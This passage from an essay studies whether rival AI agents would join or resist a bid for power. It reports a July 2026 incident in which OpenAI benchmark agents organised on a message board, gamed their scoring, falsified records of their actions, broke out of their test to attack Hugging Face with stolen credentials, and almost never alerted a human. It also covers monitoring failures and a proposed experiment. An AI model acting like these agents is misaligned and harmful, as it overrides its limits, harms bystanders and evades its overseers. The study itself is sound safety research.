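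Another of Anthropic's tests is relevant to whether B, C and D would notice a bid for power in time. Groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that showed which was right were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Evidence of a power bid might be scattered in the same way, with one odd record at each company and nothing suspicious in the information they all had.

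In the other test, an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. The agent could catch the liar because the sources' reports overlapped. A would presumably avoid telling lies that B could check against what C knew.

Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In a repeated game where each could co-operate or betray, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. Anthropic expects agents with different histories and developers to vary more, but still to behave more alike than people would.

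### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents had the chance to join an attack on a real company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark it was using to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a colleague from Redwood Research to reconstruct what the agents did from about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

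Some of the tasks were impossible because the software flaw that the agent had to use couldn't produce the required result. On 8 July an agent stuck on such a task left a message where other agents could read it, asking for ideas, and they began to reply. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of their work went into deceiving the program that would score them. They believed it would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

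On 11 July the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 of them took part and reached some of the company's private data. Among agents using the message board, participation rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them showed a way in. Early on 12 July most of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

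Software analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were seeking information about the scoring or access to it, 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 were trying to help the group. (An agent could have several reasons.) Many agents' reasoning was vague about how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Like the states that joined what they took to be the wave of the future, they may have been responding partly to other agents' enthusiasm.

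Theories of alliances predict that some members of a group will leave the risky work to others, but METR noticed no such free-riding. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. Other agents pressed them to, arguing that their own tasks were already lost and that the results might help hundreds of others.

Some of this may be behaviour that training rewarded, repeated in a setting where nobody wanted it. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents. The training also overlapped with a period when other agents had set up an earlier unauthorised message board. OpenAI says separately that some of its training tasks let models delegate work to other agents, which could then communicate with one another.

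### The agents that stayed out or objected

Many of the 500 agents that make up the gap between 1,200 and 700 may never have had the choice to join, because agents started and stopped at different times. The 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began give a better measure. More than 90% of them quickly joined, which leaves at most 53 that didn't, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

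METR describes one outright refusal, by an agent that saw signs of the attack, judged it malicious and decided to keep away. There may have been other refusals, because METR based some of its analysis of the agents' ethical reasoning on samples of 10 to 30 records.

Other agents had narrower objections. One held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it should use an email account that the agents had broken into to ask a researcher for private data. A third vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked dropped the idea. An objection could therefore restrain another agent, at least when that agent had asked. But most agents that recognised the attack as outside their task carried on. One wrote that its task was impossible and that its "peers" were attacking anyway.

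METR searched all its records for agents that thought about alerting a human. It found between three and six, less than half a percent, and none alerted anyone. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

People found out in other ways. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in an earlier run of the same benchmark on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another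 alert.

That is discouraging for anyone hoping that B would report A. In Finnveden's example, each of three systems had a 20% chance of co-operating with people, and far fewer than 20% of these agents even considered it. But nobody had offered them a reward for reporting or told them how to do it, and it would be easy to do both.

### How far the agents resembled rivals

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. They had similar tasks and were trying to deceive the same scoring program, so one agent's discovery could help them all, whereas A's victory would frustrate the goals of B, C and D. The agents were more like the collective of Agent-4's copies in *AI 2027* than an alliance between rivals. The incident suggests that if A won over a few copies of B, many of the others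 might follow, but it doesn't show how likely A would be to win over the first few.

No agent seemed to be trying to gain lasting control. Hugging Face was a bystander that had something the agents wanted. The agents also lacked the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, and the main model was a prototype OpenAI never intended to release, so a deployed system might join less readily.

The agents' skill at organising themselves is more likely to carry over to rivals. Within days they had rules for sharing files, agents responsible for particular jobs, and a system of holds and vetoes. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages digitally so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check these signatures. Rivals could use signatures to guard against A forging messages between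 them, though one agent acted on a signature without checking it. The same organising skills could help rivals stop A or plot with it.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on the questions to answer, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. This matters most for rare events, because finding a handful of missed cases could double the count of agents that considered telling a human.

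### An experiment with rivals

A direct test would need systems with different goals and something to lose, and one system that tries to take control. Anthropic's experiment with the three conflicting copies would be a good starting point. Researchers could put four agents, A, B, C and D, on an isolated network. They could give B, C and D incompatible long-term tasks and let each build up several hours of work that another agent could destroy. A would follow a script so that it behaved the same way in every run. Partway through, A would start to take over the servers, leave evidence the others could find and send B a private message asking for help.

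B could warn C and D, help A, carry on with its work or tell a human supervisor. To distinguish neutrality from buck-passing, the researchers could script A to start defeating C and D and see whether B then steps in. They could vary five conditions.

| Condition | Versions | What a difference in B's choice would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of the servers | 35%, 45% or 55% | Rivals respond to power, as Waltz argued, or give up above some level |
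| A's plan | Delete the rivals, or lock out only the human supervisors | Rivals respond to threats, as Walt argued |
| A's offer to B | Nothing, or a quarter of the servers | Rivals join for gain, as Schweller argued |
| The rivals' origin | Copies of one model, or models from three developers | Agents side with their own kind |
| Reporting | A named human contact, or no mention of one | Agents stay silent because they don't know whom to tell |

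These make 48 combinations, so 25 runs of each would take 1,200 runs. Twenty-five runs are too few to say much about a single combination, because chance alone could easily move its result by 10 percentage points. But a comparison of A's two plans would have 600 runs for each, with a typical chance error of about three points, so a 10-point difference would stand out.

Two additions would help explain the choices. Some runs could describe the systems as countries. If the models resisted a country but joined an AI system that did the same things, their advice to governments would be a poor guide to their own conduct. In other runs, A could give B its share before B helped. If B then joined far more often, distrust of A had been the obstacle, and a system that solved the commitment problem could recruit it.

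The goals are the weakest part of the design. A model that receives a goal in its instructions may drop it as soon as it detects a conflict, as Anthropic's agents often did. Researchers could instead train B, C and D to hold different goals, as they sometimes train "model organisms", models built to show a dangerous trait so that people can study it. This would be slower and more expensive, and the training might change other behaviour too.

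B might also behave well because it recognises the test. Researchers could look for signs of this in its written reasoning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, but METR found that they made little effort to disguise their reasoning. That may change if models learn that people read their reasoning.

The experiment is also risky, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI thought it had isolated. Researchers could reduce the risk by letting the agents choose only from a list of simulated actions, with no real hacking tools. B would recognise that version as a test more easily, so if every rival reported A, researchers would need to check the result under more realistic conditions, with people monitoring the agents.
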